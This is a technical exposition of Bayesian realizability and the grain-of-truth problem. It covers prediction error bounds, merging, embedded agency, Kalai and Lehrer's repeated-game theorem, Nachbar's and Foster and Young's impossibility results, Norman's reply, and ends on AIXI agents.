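# Realizability and the grain-of-truth problem for agents smaller than their environment

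## What it means for the truth to be among an agent's hypotheses

Many theorems about learning agents assume realizability, which means that the agent initially gave some probability to the process that actually produces its observations. The agents in these theorems are Bayesian, meaning they assign probabilities to a set of possible environments and update them by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Game theorists use a related condition, the grain of truth, which requires each player to start by giving positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. Kalai and Lehrer based a well-known 1993 theorem about repeated games on it.

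If the truth is among a Bayesian agent's hypotheses, an assumption called realizability, the agent's forecasts provably become accurate. But the standard proofs treat the agent as separate from its environment and able to consider every way that environment could work. A robot, a trader or a computer program running among other programs is a small part of the world it has to learn about. Other agents in that world may also be forecasting its behavior. For such an agent, realizability usually fails, and it is much less clear which of the guarantees still hold.

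### Environments, policies and mixtures

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a setting in which, at each step, an agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action, given any history. An environment assigns a probability to each possible pair of observation and reward, given any history and action. Everything other than the agent is part of the environment, including other agents.

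Much of the theory starts from a simpler case with no actions, in which the agent watches a stream of bits and forecasts the next one. The agent has a hypothesis class, a finite or countable set of candidate environments, and a prior, which gives each candidate ν a weight w(ν) above zero, with the weights adding up to one. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average of what the candidates predict. For a string of bits x,

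ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability that candidate ν gives to the string. After the agent has seen x, the posterior weight of ν is w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x): candidates that gave the data a high probability gain weight at the expense of the others.

Suppose an agent's hypothesis class contains a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four, each with weight 1/2. Two heads in a row have probability 1/4 under the fair coin and 9/16 under the biased one, so the mixture gives them probability 13/32. After seeing them, the agent gives the biased coin a posterior weight of 9/13, about 0.69, and the mixture's probability for a third head is about 0.67. Because Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, a hypothesis that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the agent sees. If the coin in fact lands heads nine times in ten, the agent can become arbitrarily close to certain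 of the 3/4 coin, but it will never give the true hypothesis any weight.

### What a prior weight on the truth guarantees

Call the true environment μ and its prior weight w. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w · μ(x). So for every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x).

This property is called dominance, and nearly all the other results follow from it, including a limit on the agent's total forecasting error. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2003) states this limit for any finite set of symbols.

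The derivation is short. Dominance means that ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w) for every string. Averaging over the strings that μ generates gives the relative entropy between μ and ξ, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the average cannot exceed ln(1/w) either. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step. At each step, the squared gap between the true and the forecast probability, added up over the possible symbols, is no larger than that step's relative entropy. Putting this together, for any number of steps n,

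Σₜ E[ Σₐ (μ(a | past) − ξ(a | past))² ] ≤ ln(1/w),

where t runs from 1 to n, a runs over the symbols and E is the average over what μ generates.

With w = 1/1024, the right-hand side is 6.93, however long the agent watches. The sum counts the errors for both bits, which are equal in size, so the expected squared error in the probability of a 1 adds up to at most half of this, 3.47. The expected number of steps at which this probability is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 347. The bound doesn't determine when those steps occur, and they could all come after the millionth bit.

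Leike gives a simpler version for an environment with no randomness. If the agent always bets on the likelier bit, it bets wrong only when the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less. Each mistake therefore at least halves the mixture's probability for the string so far, and dominance keeps that probability at w or above. With w = 1/1024, the agent can make at most ten mistakes.

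A complicated truth has a small prior weight w. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, gives a weight of roughly 2^−K to a hypothesis that takes K bits to write as a program. For deterministic sequences, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the resulting limit on total prediction error as K · ln 2. For a hypothesis of a million bits, this limit is about 693,000, which is finite but of little use to an agent that will see fewer observations than that.

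Hutter also covers the case where the truth is outside the class but some hypothesis in the class stays within a total relative entropy c of it over the whole future. The bound then holds with c added. This condition is strict because small differences add up. The relative entropy between a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a fair coin is only about 0.02 per toss, but the total reaches 20 after a thousand tosses and keeps growing.

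One guarantee, a bound on regret, holds even when the truth is not in the class. Regret is the amount an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark. In problems of action, the loss is in reward and the benchmark might be the best policy. In forecasting, a common measure is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves from dominance that on every sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most −log w, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. The agent therefore does nearly as well as its best hypothesis, which is useful only if that hypothesis is good. The result also depends on the class being countable. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, describes uncountable classes for which every Bayesian mixture has a large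 regret although some other predictor has none. He recommends choosing a class big enough to include the truth, even if this somewhat increases worst-case error.

### Merging, and what an agent must not rule out

The bound above concerns the next bit. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger kind of convergence, called merging, in which the agent's forecasts of the whole infinite future come to agree with the true probabilities. As Leike states the theorem, if the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's prior, then with probability one under the true distribution, the largest gap between the agent's probability and the true probability of any event shrinks to zero. Absolute continuity means that every event with prior probability zero also has true probability zero.

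Leike's coin examples show what absolute continuity requires. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, when the true probability is 1/3. Every finite run of tosses has positive probability under both coins, so the agent never sees anything it considers impossible. But it gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being at most one half, an event whose true probability is one. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and the agent keeps forecasting heads with probability 2/3 forever.

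A prior that puts positive weight on the truth dominates it, and dominance implies absolute continuity, but the theorem does not require positive weight. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin is fair, when in fact it lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tail and is fair from then on. The agent's prior does not dominate the truth, because the ratio of the agent's probability to the true probability on a run of t heads is (3/4)^t, which tends to zero. Absolute continuity still holds, because a tail eventually comes with probability one, and after it the agent's predictions are exactly right.

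Useful forecasting does not always need merging. An agent with a uniform prior over all possible biases of a coin gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.37. If 0.37 is the true bias, the agent never merges, because that probability stays at zero. Its forecast for the next toss still converges to 0.37. The merging theorem also does not bound how long an agent takes to reach any given degree of agreement.

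### Why good forecasts do not make good actions

An agent sees the results of only the actions it takes. A Bayesian agent can therefore learn to forecast its own future perfectly while staying wrong about the results of every action it avoids.

An agent chooses between two levers at each step. Lever A always pays 0.5. The agent has two hypotheses about lever B: with weight 0.9, the first pull of B stops all rewards for good, and with weight 0.1, B pays 1 every time. In fact B pays 1 every time, so the truth is among the agent's hypotheses and has substantial weight. But an agent that maximizes its long-run expected reward pulls A forever, because A pays 0.5 per step and switching to B has an expected reward of only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 per step. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about A, so the posterior never changes. The agent correctly predicts everything it sees, but its regret against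 the best policy grows by 0.5 per step, reaching 500 after a thousand steps.

Leike makes the general point by distinguishing the value of the agent's own policy, which a Bayesian agent learns, from the value of actions it does not take, about which it gets no evidence. He also examines a partial remedy, posterior sampling (or Thompson sampling), in which the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. In the lever example, one draw in ten on average leads the agent to pull B, and it then learns the truth. Leike proves that in the long run such an agent earns as much from its current position as the best policy would from there. But if B had been the trap, the agent would still have pulled it sooner or later, and it would count as optimal because every policy earns nothing from inside the trap. To derive a bound on regret from this result, Leike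 has to assume that the environment lets an agent recover from its mistakes. All of this still assumes realizability.

### The agent is too small

Even a carefully chosen prior can fail to satisfy the realizability assumption, because the agent may be too small to represent its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of its environment, illustrates this problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game it might be. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. A fully detailed model of that world would contain a fully detailed model of Emmy, including the model in her head. That self-model alone would have to be as big as she is, leaving no room to model the rest of the world.

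An agent smaller than its environment might still have the truth among its hypotheses. A short program can contain a complete description of its own source code, and the laws of a very large world might fit on a page. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to work out their consequences only roughly. The agent lacks the room and time to track the state of the world and compute forecasts from its laws. This causes trouble for a Bayesian, because the update needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data. If the agent cannot calculate that probability, it cannot tell how much weight the right hypothesis should get, even with that hypothesis on its list.

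### The world can contain the agent's forecasts

More memory would help an agent that is too small to represent its environment, but it would not address self-reference, which arises when the environment depends on what the agent predicts. Demski and Garrabrant compare self-reference to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

The mathematical version is an environment that runs a copy of the agent's forecaster. At each step it computes the agent's probability that the next bit is 1, then outputs 0 if that probability is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Suppose the agent's hypothesis class contains this contrary environment with some weight w > 0, and the forecaster is the computable mixture ξ over that class.

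- At every step the mixture gives the bit that actually comes a probability of at most 1/2. After t steps its probability for the whole string is therefore at most 2^−t.
- The contrary environment has no randomness, so it gives the same string probability 1. By dominance the mixture must give it at least w.
- Hence w ≤ 2^−t for every t, which no positive w satisfies. With w = 1/1024 the contradiction arrives at the eleventh bit.

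So no class that contains the contrary environment can have a computable mixture as the agent's predictor. Computability matters only because the environment has to calculate the agent's forecast before inverting it. If the mixture is computable, the contrary environment is an ordinary program, and a class of all computable environments would have to include it. The mixture over all computable environments must therefore be uncomputable. Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a universal inductive logic.

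No program can defeat an uncomputable predictor by running it and doing the opposite of what it predicts, because no program can run it. An uncomputable sequence can still defeat it in principle. An appendix to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) constructs one that is fully determined, with each bit the opposite of what the universal predictor predicts. The problem also returns when there are two uncomputable agents. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with a universal prior over environments, is outside its own hypothesis class, so a world that contains a second AIXI is too.

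Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses the contrary sequence to show how long a predictor must be. The program that outputs the opposite of each of a predictor's forecasts is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor. A predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence that programs of up to n bits can generate must therefore be about n bits long itself, even with unlimited time and data. Small predictors can still succeed on some complicated sequences. One that always forecasts 0, for example, succeeds on every sequence that ends in zeros, however complicated its opening. Legg's result guarantees that each simple predictor fails on at least one simple sequence, but it doesn't establish how often a real agent would meet that sequence.

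Demski and Garrabrant call realizability in ordinary machine learning a "technical convenience", an assumption that may be false but is seldom contradictory. They call the grain of truth in games "technically demanding", because the players' strategies depend on one another's forecasts and the assumption can contradict itself. They grant that the mixture's log-loss guarantee holds without realizability, so a prior over computable environments should not be read as a claim that the world is computable. But they object that such theories define rationality in terms of an agent much larger than its environment, and that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well, rather than just predicts well, all assume realizability. They also warn that the posterior may oscillate forever when none of the hypotheses is true.

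### What would count as a prediction about a real system

Most of these results concern infinite time, ideal machines or both. A bounded system is a real agent with finite memory, computation and time. A claim about such a system is a prediction only if it includes an observable quantity, a finite time by which to observe it, and a predicted result that might not occur.

The merging theorem fails this test because it sets no deadline, so an agent whose forecasts are still poor after a million steps is consistent with it. The error bound does better, since it holds at every finite n, but it measures forecasts against the true probabilities, which only someone who built the environment knows. An experimenter could write down 1,024 random processes, pick one, let a forecaster watch 5,000 bits from it and add up the squared errors. For a program that computes the mixture with equal weights, the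 average total over many runs will be at most 6.93, and a higher average would only reveal a bug. A trained neural network that nobody programmed to be a mixture could exceed 6.93. An average of 40 would show that the network does not forecast like a Bayesian with those 1,024 hypotheses and equal weights.

Testing the self-reference argument requires the same care. If an opponent runs an exact copy of a deterministic forecaster and outputs the opposite of each prediction, the forecaster will miss every bit by construction, so the result is known in advance. An opponent that sees only the forecaster's past forecasts, and not its code, makes a better experiment because the forecaster's error rate after a thousand rounds could be almost anything.

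## Two Bayesian players learning each other in a repeated game

When two Bayesian agents meet, each is part of the environment that the other has to learn. Game theorists study this through repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice round after round. In each round the players act simultaneously, receive payoffs and then see each other's actions. A strategy assigns a probability to each action after every possible history of play. In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and economists have long wanted to explain why players would reach one.

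In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) explained Nash equilibrium as a result of learning. Each player starts with private beliefs about the others' strategies, plays a best response to those beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually choose, the players learn to predict one another, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Most of the later dispute is about how plausible this compatibility condition is.

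### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The game goes on forever, and players discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff k rounds from now counts for 0.9^k of its value.
- Each player knows his or her own payoffs. Nobody needs to know anyone else's.
- Everyone sees every past action.
- Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, so it maximizes expected discounted payoff.
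- The true probabilities of the possible courses of play are absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs, so nobody rules out an event that can in fact happen.

The 1991 working paper by Kalai and Lehrer used the simpler and slightly stronger assumption of a grain of truth. The players don't need to share a prior or believe that their opponents are rational.

It follows that, for every epsilon above zero, with probability one there comes a round after which the players accurately forecast the rest of the game, called the continuation game, and play close to an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of it. A smaller epsilon may take longer to reach.

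### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium

The proof has three steps.

1. **Merging.** A player's beliefs, together with the player's own strategy, give a probability to every possible course of play. By the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, absolute continuity makes these probabilities converge to the true ones.
2. **Subjective equilibrium.** A best response to the original beliefs is also a best response to the updated beliefs, after any history to which the player gave positive probability. So from some round on, each player is optimizing against beliefs that are nearly right about what will happen. Game theorists call this situation a subjective equilibrium. Players in it can still be badly wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.
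3. **Nash equilibrium.** There is an approximate Nash equilibrium that produces almost the same play as any such subjective equilibrium.

The last step, from correct forecasts to a Nash equilibrium, is the least obvious. If two players, Ann and Ben, forecast exactly what will happen, we can change Ben's strategy only after histories that Ann could cause by deviating alone, so that he does there whatever Ann expected. We can change Ann's strategy in the same way to fit Ben's expectations. Everyone sees every action, so it is always clear who deviated, and the two sets of changes don't conflict. Against Ben's new strategy, a deviation by Ann earns what she thought it would, and she had already judged it no better than her own strategy. The same goes for Ben, so the new strategies are a Nash equilibrium, and they produce the same play as the original ones.

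Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, follows a companion paper by Kalai and Lehrer in considering forecasts that are only nearly right. Discounting makes payoffs in distant rounds negligible, so the proof can cut the game off after a fixed number of rounds. If a sequence of strategies had forecasting errors shrinking to zero but stayed at least a fixed distance from every equilibrium, a subsequence would converge to strategies with no forecasting error that were still far from equilibrium, which the argument for exact forecasts rules out.

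The players' real strategies need not be an equilibrium. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Ann and Ben each believe that the other will always defect, so both defect forever. But each would switch to cooperation for good if the other cooperated once. With a discount factor of 0.9, either could give up 1 in one round and then earn 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 27 instead of 10. Neither ever tries this, so their forecasts are always correct. The theorem guarantees only that their play matches that of an equilibrium, in this case the one in which both players really would defect whatever happened.

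### A prisoner's dilemma with an unknown end date

The following example adapts the prisoner's dilemma that Kalai and Lehrer used to illustrate their theorem, keeping the same payoffs and discount factor. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until someone defects or a fixed round t arrives, and then defect forever. One of these strategies sets no round t, so it never defects first.

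Ann gives probability 1/2 to Ben having no end date, 1/4 to an end date of 1, 1/8 to 2, 1/16 to 3, and so on. She expects a total of 13 from defecting immediately and 13.5 from cooperating once and defecting in round 2. The case for waiting gets stronger as rounds pass without a defection, so her best response is to have no end date.

Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that Ann will defect in round 5 and a 10% chance that she has no end date. He wants to defect just before she does. Defecting in round 4 gives him an expected total of 18.34, against 17.14 for waiting until round 5 and 17.60 for cooperating as long as Ann does, so his actual strategy has end date 4. Ann gave this strategy a prior probability of 1/32, and Ben gave hers 1/10, so both priors contain a grain of truth.

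| Rounds of mutual cooperation so far | Ann's probability that Ben defects next | Ann's probability that Ben has no end date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/18 | 8/9 |

Ann grows more confident in a false hypothesis for three rounds. When Ben defects in round 4, only the date-4 strategy fits her observations, and its posterior probability jumps to 1. From round 5 on, both players defect forever and forecast this correctly, and their continuation play is a Nash equilibrium, as the theorem implies. Ann's total squared forecasting error is 1.98, of which 1.78 comes from round 4. The total is within the limit of ln 32, or about 3.47, implied by her prior weight on the truth.

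Ben's forecasts are correct in every round, because both of his hypotheses predicted cooperation up to round 4 and defection after his own defection. His posterior therefore stays at 90% and 10% forever. If he had kept cooperating, Ann would have too, and his total would have been 30. His mistaken belief led him to defect, which lowered his total by 11.66 and kept him from testing the belief.

The example also shows why the theorem puts no limit on how long the players take to reach accurate forecasts. Suppose Ben is 90% sure that Ann will defect in round 1001. The same calculation now leads him to defect in round 1000. By then Ann thinks the chance of a defection in that round is less than one in 10^300. Both players still satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but Ann can't accurately forecast the whole future before round 1001. Moving the defection Ben expects to a later round can delay her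 accurate forecasts for as long as one likes.

### Leaving the real strategy out

Suppose Ann's prior omits date 4 and gives its 1/32 probability to the strategy with no end date. Nothing changes for three rounds. Then Ben does something that none of her remaining hypotheses allows, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. Her posterior is undefined, and the theory doesn't determine what she should do next.

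Omitting the truth from a prior can also cause an error that never becomes visible. This time Ben has no end date, but Ann is sure that he has one. She gives each date t the probability 0.2 × 0.8^(t−1). Each cooperative round eliminates one date, and when she rescales the remaining probabilities, she gets the same distribution over the dates still ahead. After a thousand rounds of cooperation, she still thinks there is a 20% chance that Ben will defect in the next round. Her prior gives probability zero to Ben cooperating forever, which is certain to happen, yet no single observation contradicts it.

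Cooperating is still her best response. She expects a discounted total of 15 from cooperating and 13.2 from defecting, and she actually receives 30. Both players cooperate forever, which is an equilibrium path, so play can reach an equilibrium even when a player's prior leaves out the truth. If Ann were more pessimistic and put the chance at 0.4 per round instead of 0.2, she would defect in round 1 and end up with 14.

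### Matching pennies and Nachbar's objection

These examples took the priors as given. The theorem would explain more if it followed from a general feature of sensible players, such as caution. We might expect a player who spreads the prior over a wide enough range of strategies to include the opponent's actual one.

Nachbar's 1996 draft of a paper on this problem points out that for every way of forecasting an opponent, there is a contrary strategy that defeats it, so no prior can cover every strategy. Cautious players must therefore consider a restricted but varied set of strategies. The published version, *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1997), showed that in many games, if the players optimize against beliefs that are diverse in a particular sense, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not face.

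The standard example is matching pennies. Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Ben if the faces match and loses 1 to him if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each shows heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose each player considers only two strategies for the other, "always heads" and "always tails", each with probability 1/2. If either player used one of these strategies, a single round would reveal which. Say both show heads in round 1. Ann is now certain that Ben will show heads again, so she shows heads. Ben is certain that Ann will show heads again, so he shows tails, which rules out both of Ann's hypotheses. Ann's best response to her beliefs was to copy Ben's first move from round 2 on, and Ben's was to do the opposite of Ann's first move. Neither player had considered that the other might use such a rule.

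Letting the players consider a larger set of strategies does not remove the problem. If they consider every strategy that depends on the last k rounds, the best response is to work out which of these strategies the opponent is using. This generally requires remembering more than k rounds, so the best response is usually outside the set.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, published in 2005, gives the general result in terms of the sets of strategies that the players consider possible. It concerns three properties:

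- **Learnability:** if both players used strategies from these sets, each would learn to forecast the other's next action accurately in nearly all rounds.
- **Consistency:** for each player, the set contains a strategy that is as close as one likes to a best response to that player's own beliefs.
- **Caution and symmetry, or CS:** if one player's set contains some strategy without randomization, the other player's set contains a version of it with the actions relabeled in any way. A set that contains a randomizing strategy must also contain a simpler one that always picks an action to which the randomizing strategy gives reasonable probability.

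For a large class of games, no beliefs give all three properties. This is true at every discount factor if each player's pure maxmin payoff is strictly lower than their minmax payoff, a condition that Nachbar calls MM. The pure maxmin payoff is the most that a player can guarantee with one fixed action, whatever the other does. The minmax payoff is what the player can get by responding optimally when the other randomizes in the most damaging way. In matching pennies, the two payoffs are −1 and 0. If players are sufficiently impatient, this is also true of every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one at least as good as any other against everything the opponent might do.

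In matching pennies, suppose Ann plays any non-randomizing strategy that Ben considers possible for her. By CS, she considers a strategy possible for Ben that runs the same rule and shows the opposite face, which Nachbar calls the evil twin. Ann would lose every round against it, and by learnability she would come to foresee this. But she can always expect 0 by tossing a coin, so her strategy can't be a best response to her beliefs. A randomizing strategy is optimal only if all the actions it mixes are optimal, so randomizing doesn't help either, and consistency fails.

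The 2003 paper also shows that the conflict remains if players randomize and accept slightly less than the best payoff. For matching pennies with a discount factor of 0.9, the inequalities in the proof allow any shortfall below 0.5 in the discounted total, if the simpler version of each randomizing strategy always takes its likelier action. That is a considerable shortfall, since a single round is worth 1.

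The result depends mostly on CS. Many natural sets of strategies satisfy it, including those with a fixed memory and those that a finite automaton or a computer program can carry out. The end-date strategies of the prisoner's dilemma don't, because the relabeled version of a strategy with no end date would have to defect while the other player cooperates and cooperate after the other player defects, and no end-date strategy does this. Ann and Ben could learn about each other because they had already agreed on what kind of game they were playing. In Nachbar's interpretation, a theory that needs such agreement has put part of the equilibrium into the players' beliefs before the first round.

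The 1996 draft states explicitly that the result shows only that failure can't be ruled out. Nachbar would give up CS before either of the other two properties, because CS ignores payoffs and a good theory of how players form beliefs would take them into account. The result doesn't apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defection is a dominant action in each round, so an impatient player can defect forever whatever their beliefs.

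### Forecasting an opponent whose payoffs are unknown

Players with richer beliefs can avoid seeing events they thought impossible and still fail to predict each other. For example, Ann and Ben might each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, with a uniform prior over it. After the other has shown heads h times in n rounds, each forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). Each shows heads when indifferent. Both show heads in round 1, and then Ann shows heads and Ben shows tails in rounds 2 and 3. In round 4, Ben forecasts heads with probability 4/5, but Ann shows tails with certainty because Ben has shown tails more often than heads.

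This procedure is known as fictitious play. In matching pennies, the long-run share of heads approaches one half for both players, so an observer who counted outcomes would think they had found the equilibrium. But each player believes the other's choices are coin flips and forecasts heads with a probability that approaches 1/2, when the other is in fact following a rule that determines its choice in almost every round.

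Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games no learning rule, Bayesian or otherwise, lets two rational players both learn to predict each other. They add a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. The amounts are drawn once, before play begins, from a continuous range, and each player learns only his or her own. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the player's forecasts and the opponent's true probabilities goes to zero, which allows occasional errors. If the random amounts are small enough and the players are perfectly rational, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

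The reasoning is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose Ann's payoff for matching on heads is 1.02 instead of 1. She is then indifferent between heads and tails only if she thinks Ben will show heads with probability 2/4.02, about 0.4975. Her forecast depends on what she has seen, so after ten rounds it can take at most 4^10 values, one for each possible history, while her payoff is drawn from a continuum. The chance that she is ever exactly indifferent is zero, so she always shows one face with certainty, and so does Ben. They cannot both forecast well, because each would then be nearly certain which face the other will show, and whoever was about to lose would switch.

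Patient players might accept a loss now for the sake of later rounds, so the proof for them takes more steps. Suppose both players forecast well over many rounds. The game is nearly zero-sum and either player can get about 0 by tossing a coin, so both must expect about 0 from then on. If Ann were nearly certain to show a particular face, Ben would foresee it, win that round, and toss a coin from then on, which would earn him clearly more than 0. So both must randomize in that round and, by the same reasoning, throughout a long run of later rounds. But a player randomizes only when indifferent, so Ann would have to be exactly indifferent between showing heads throughout that run and showing tails throughout it, which has probability zero once the run is long enough.

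This result doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which assumes absolute continuity, because that assumption fails here. The result also depends heavily on perfect rationality. If Ben tosses a fair coin, Ann, with her payoff of 1.02, earns 0.01 per round by always showing heads and 0.005 by tossing a coin herself. If both players tossed coins and expected the other to, both would forecast each other's probabilities perfectly, and Ann would earn only 0.005 per round less than she could. Norman cites a related 2015 theorem by the economist Yuichi Noguchi, which shows that players whose behavior is smooth and nearly optimal can converge to an approximate equilibrium in games with random payoffs, given carefully built priors and a limit on complexity.

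Ann's forecast of one half might also be a good forecast about all the opponents Ben could be, given the payoffs he might have, because half of them may show heads next. Nachbar notes that in games with private payoffs, players can learn how an opponent's strategy depends on payoffs without learning to predict the particular opponent they face. Whether this counts as successful learning depends on what the forecast is for.

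### Norman's reply

Nachbar requires that players be able to learn any play that strategies in the set could generate, including play that no sensible player would continue. This is reasonable in matching pennies, where Ben wants to do what hurts Ann. It seems excessive in a coordination game where each player gains 1 if they choose differently and loses 1 if they choose alike. There Ann's evil twin copies her every move, so both lose in every round. If Ben were optimizing and could foresee this, he would stop copying her.

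Norman therefore weakens learnability, requiring only that players learn to predict the play produced by the near-best strategies in the set. He calls this optimizing learnability. Together with consistency, it ensures that play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, with closeness measured so that the distant future counts for little. The conflict persists under this weaker requirement only if the strategy that hurts Ann is also good for Ben.

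This leads to a condition that Norman calls MM\*. A player's pure maxmin\* payoff is the highest payoff they can get from a fixed action when the other player chooses, among the best replies to that action, the one that is worst for the first player. A game satisfies MM\* if each player's pure maxmin\* payoff is strictly lower than their minmax payoff.

| Game | Pure maxmin | Pure maxmin\* | Minmax | MM | MM\* |
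|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | −1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Coordination by choosing differently | −1 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 5, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no |

In matching pennies, Ben's best reply to either face Ann fixes on is the opposite one, so her maxmin\* payoff is −1. Her minmax payoff is 0, which is what she gets against Ben's most damaging strategy, a fair coin. Since −1 is below 0, the condition holds for Ann, and by symmetry for Ben. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is always the best reply, so Ann gets 0 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, and her maxmin\* payoff is 1. Her minmax payoff is also 1, since the worst Ben can do is defect, and her best response is to defect as well. The condition requires a strict inequality, so it fails.

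Norman proves that in MM\* games the conflict remains for players with a discount factor below some limit. The proof needs this limit because patient players might have reasons not to play the best reply of the moment. In matching pennies, patience doesn't seem to remove the conflict. If two players with the same discount factor don't randomize and correctly foresee a long stretch of play, their expected totals nearly cancel, and neither can be much below 0, so both are about 0. Whoever is about to lose the next round could then do better by switching faces, winning 1, and tossing coins afterward. Foster and Young's proof uses the same idea. Norman also shows that in MM games the conflict exists at any discount factor if the near-best strategies always give every action some probability.

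In his main positive example, which concerns coordination, both players know that strategies depend on at most κ past rounds, and each has a uniform prior over all such strategies for the other. If κ is large enough, they learn to predict each other, and play approaches an equilibrium. In the proof, the players randomize until they happen to coordinate, then keep coordinating. If there are two actions and each player chooses by flipping a fair coin, the chance that they have still not coordinated after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Nachbar's version of learnability would fail on some histories in which they never coordinate, but these have probability zero.

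The example relies on a shared limit on memory. Norman says that the players must know this limit, not just that memory is finite, because otherwise an opponent could behave in new ways arbitrarily late in the game. His reply therefore reduces how much the players must agree on before they start, but they still need some agreement. The prisoner's dilemma is outside MM\*, but this implies only that this particular obstacle is absent. Ben's beliefs in the end-date example also lead to equilibrium, but only after ending cooperation that Ann would have continued forever.

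### What this settles for finite players

Much of the debate concerns long-run behavior. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rounds after round 50 carry only about 0.5% of the game's total weight, as valued at the start. Learning to predict the opponent only by round 1,000 is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but it adds almost nothing to a player's payoff as valued at the start. The theorem is most useful for players who need to learn the least, because their priors already give substantial weight to the truth.

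A grain of truth has one consequence that an experimenter could check in finite time. If the opponent's strategy doesn't randomize, the limit on a Bayesian forecaster's total squared error holds in every run, so a measured total of S means that the player gave that strategy a prior weight of at most e^(−S). In fictitious play, the error is about 0.5 per round once forecasts are near 1/2. After 100 such rounds, a Bayesian player's prior weight on the opponent's strategy can't have been more than about 2 × 10^−22. The test requires access to the player's forecasts and doesn't measure how well the player is earning.

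Nachbar's result seems the most relevant of the three to real programs, because it still holds when players optimize only approximately, and sets of strategies defined by limited memory or computation satisfy its richness condition.

 

If two programs each model the other as having at most k rounds of memory, and each can learn to predict such opponents, then a good response to either program's forecasts requires more than k rounds of memory. A program limited to k rounds has to settle for a response that is noticeably worse by its own estimate, while one that can use more falls outside its opponent's hypotheses. Foster and Young's result is less of a problem for such programs, because few of them optimize exactly and many randomize even when they aren't indifferent between actions.

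Some theories give up part of the Bayesian approach instead. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, Foster and Young (2003) describe players who hold one hypothesis about the opponent at a time, play a nearly best reply to it, test it against recent actions, and replace it if it fails. These players can abandon a hypothesis they once thought certain, which Bayes' rule never allows. Kang has since applied the results on Bayesian players to language models in repeated games. For idealized players with no limits on computation, a reflective oracle can be used to build a class of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. A reflective oracle is a device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device.

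## AIXI agents that model one another through a reflective oracle

Unlimited memory and computing power are not enough for two Bayesian agents to learn about each other. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has both and still fails. It gives some prior weight to every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, meaning that the program's estimates rise toward the right value but there is no way to tell how much further they will rise. Environments with shorter programs get more weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the resulting mixture.

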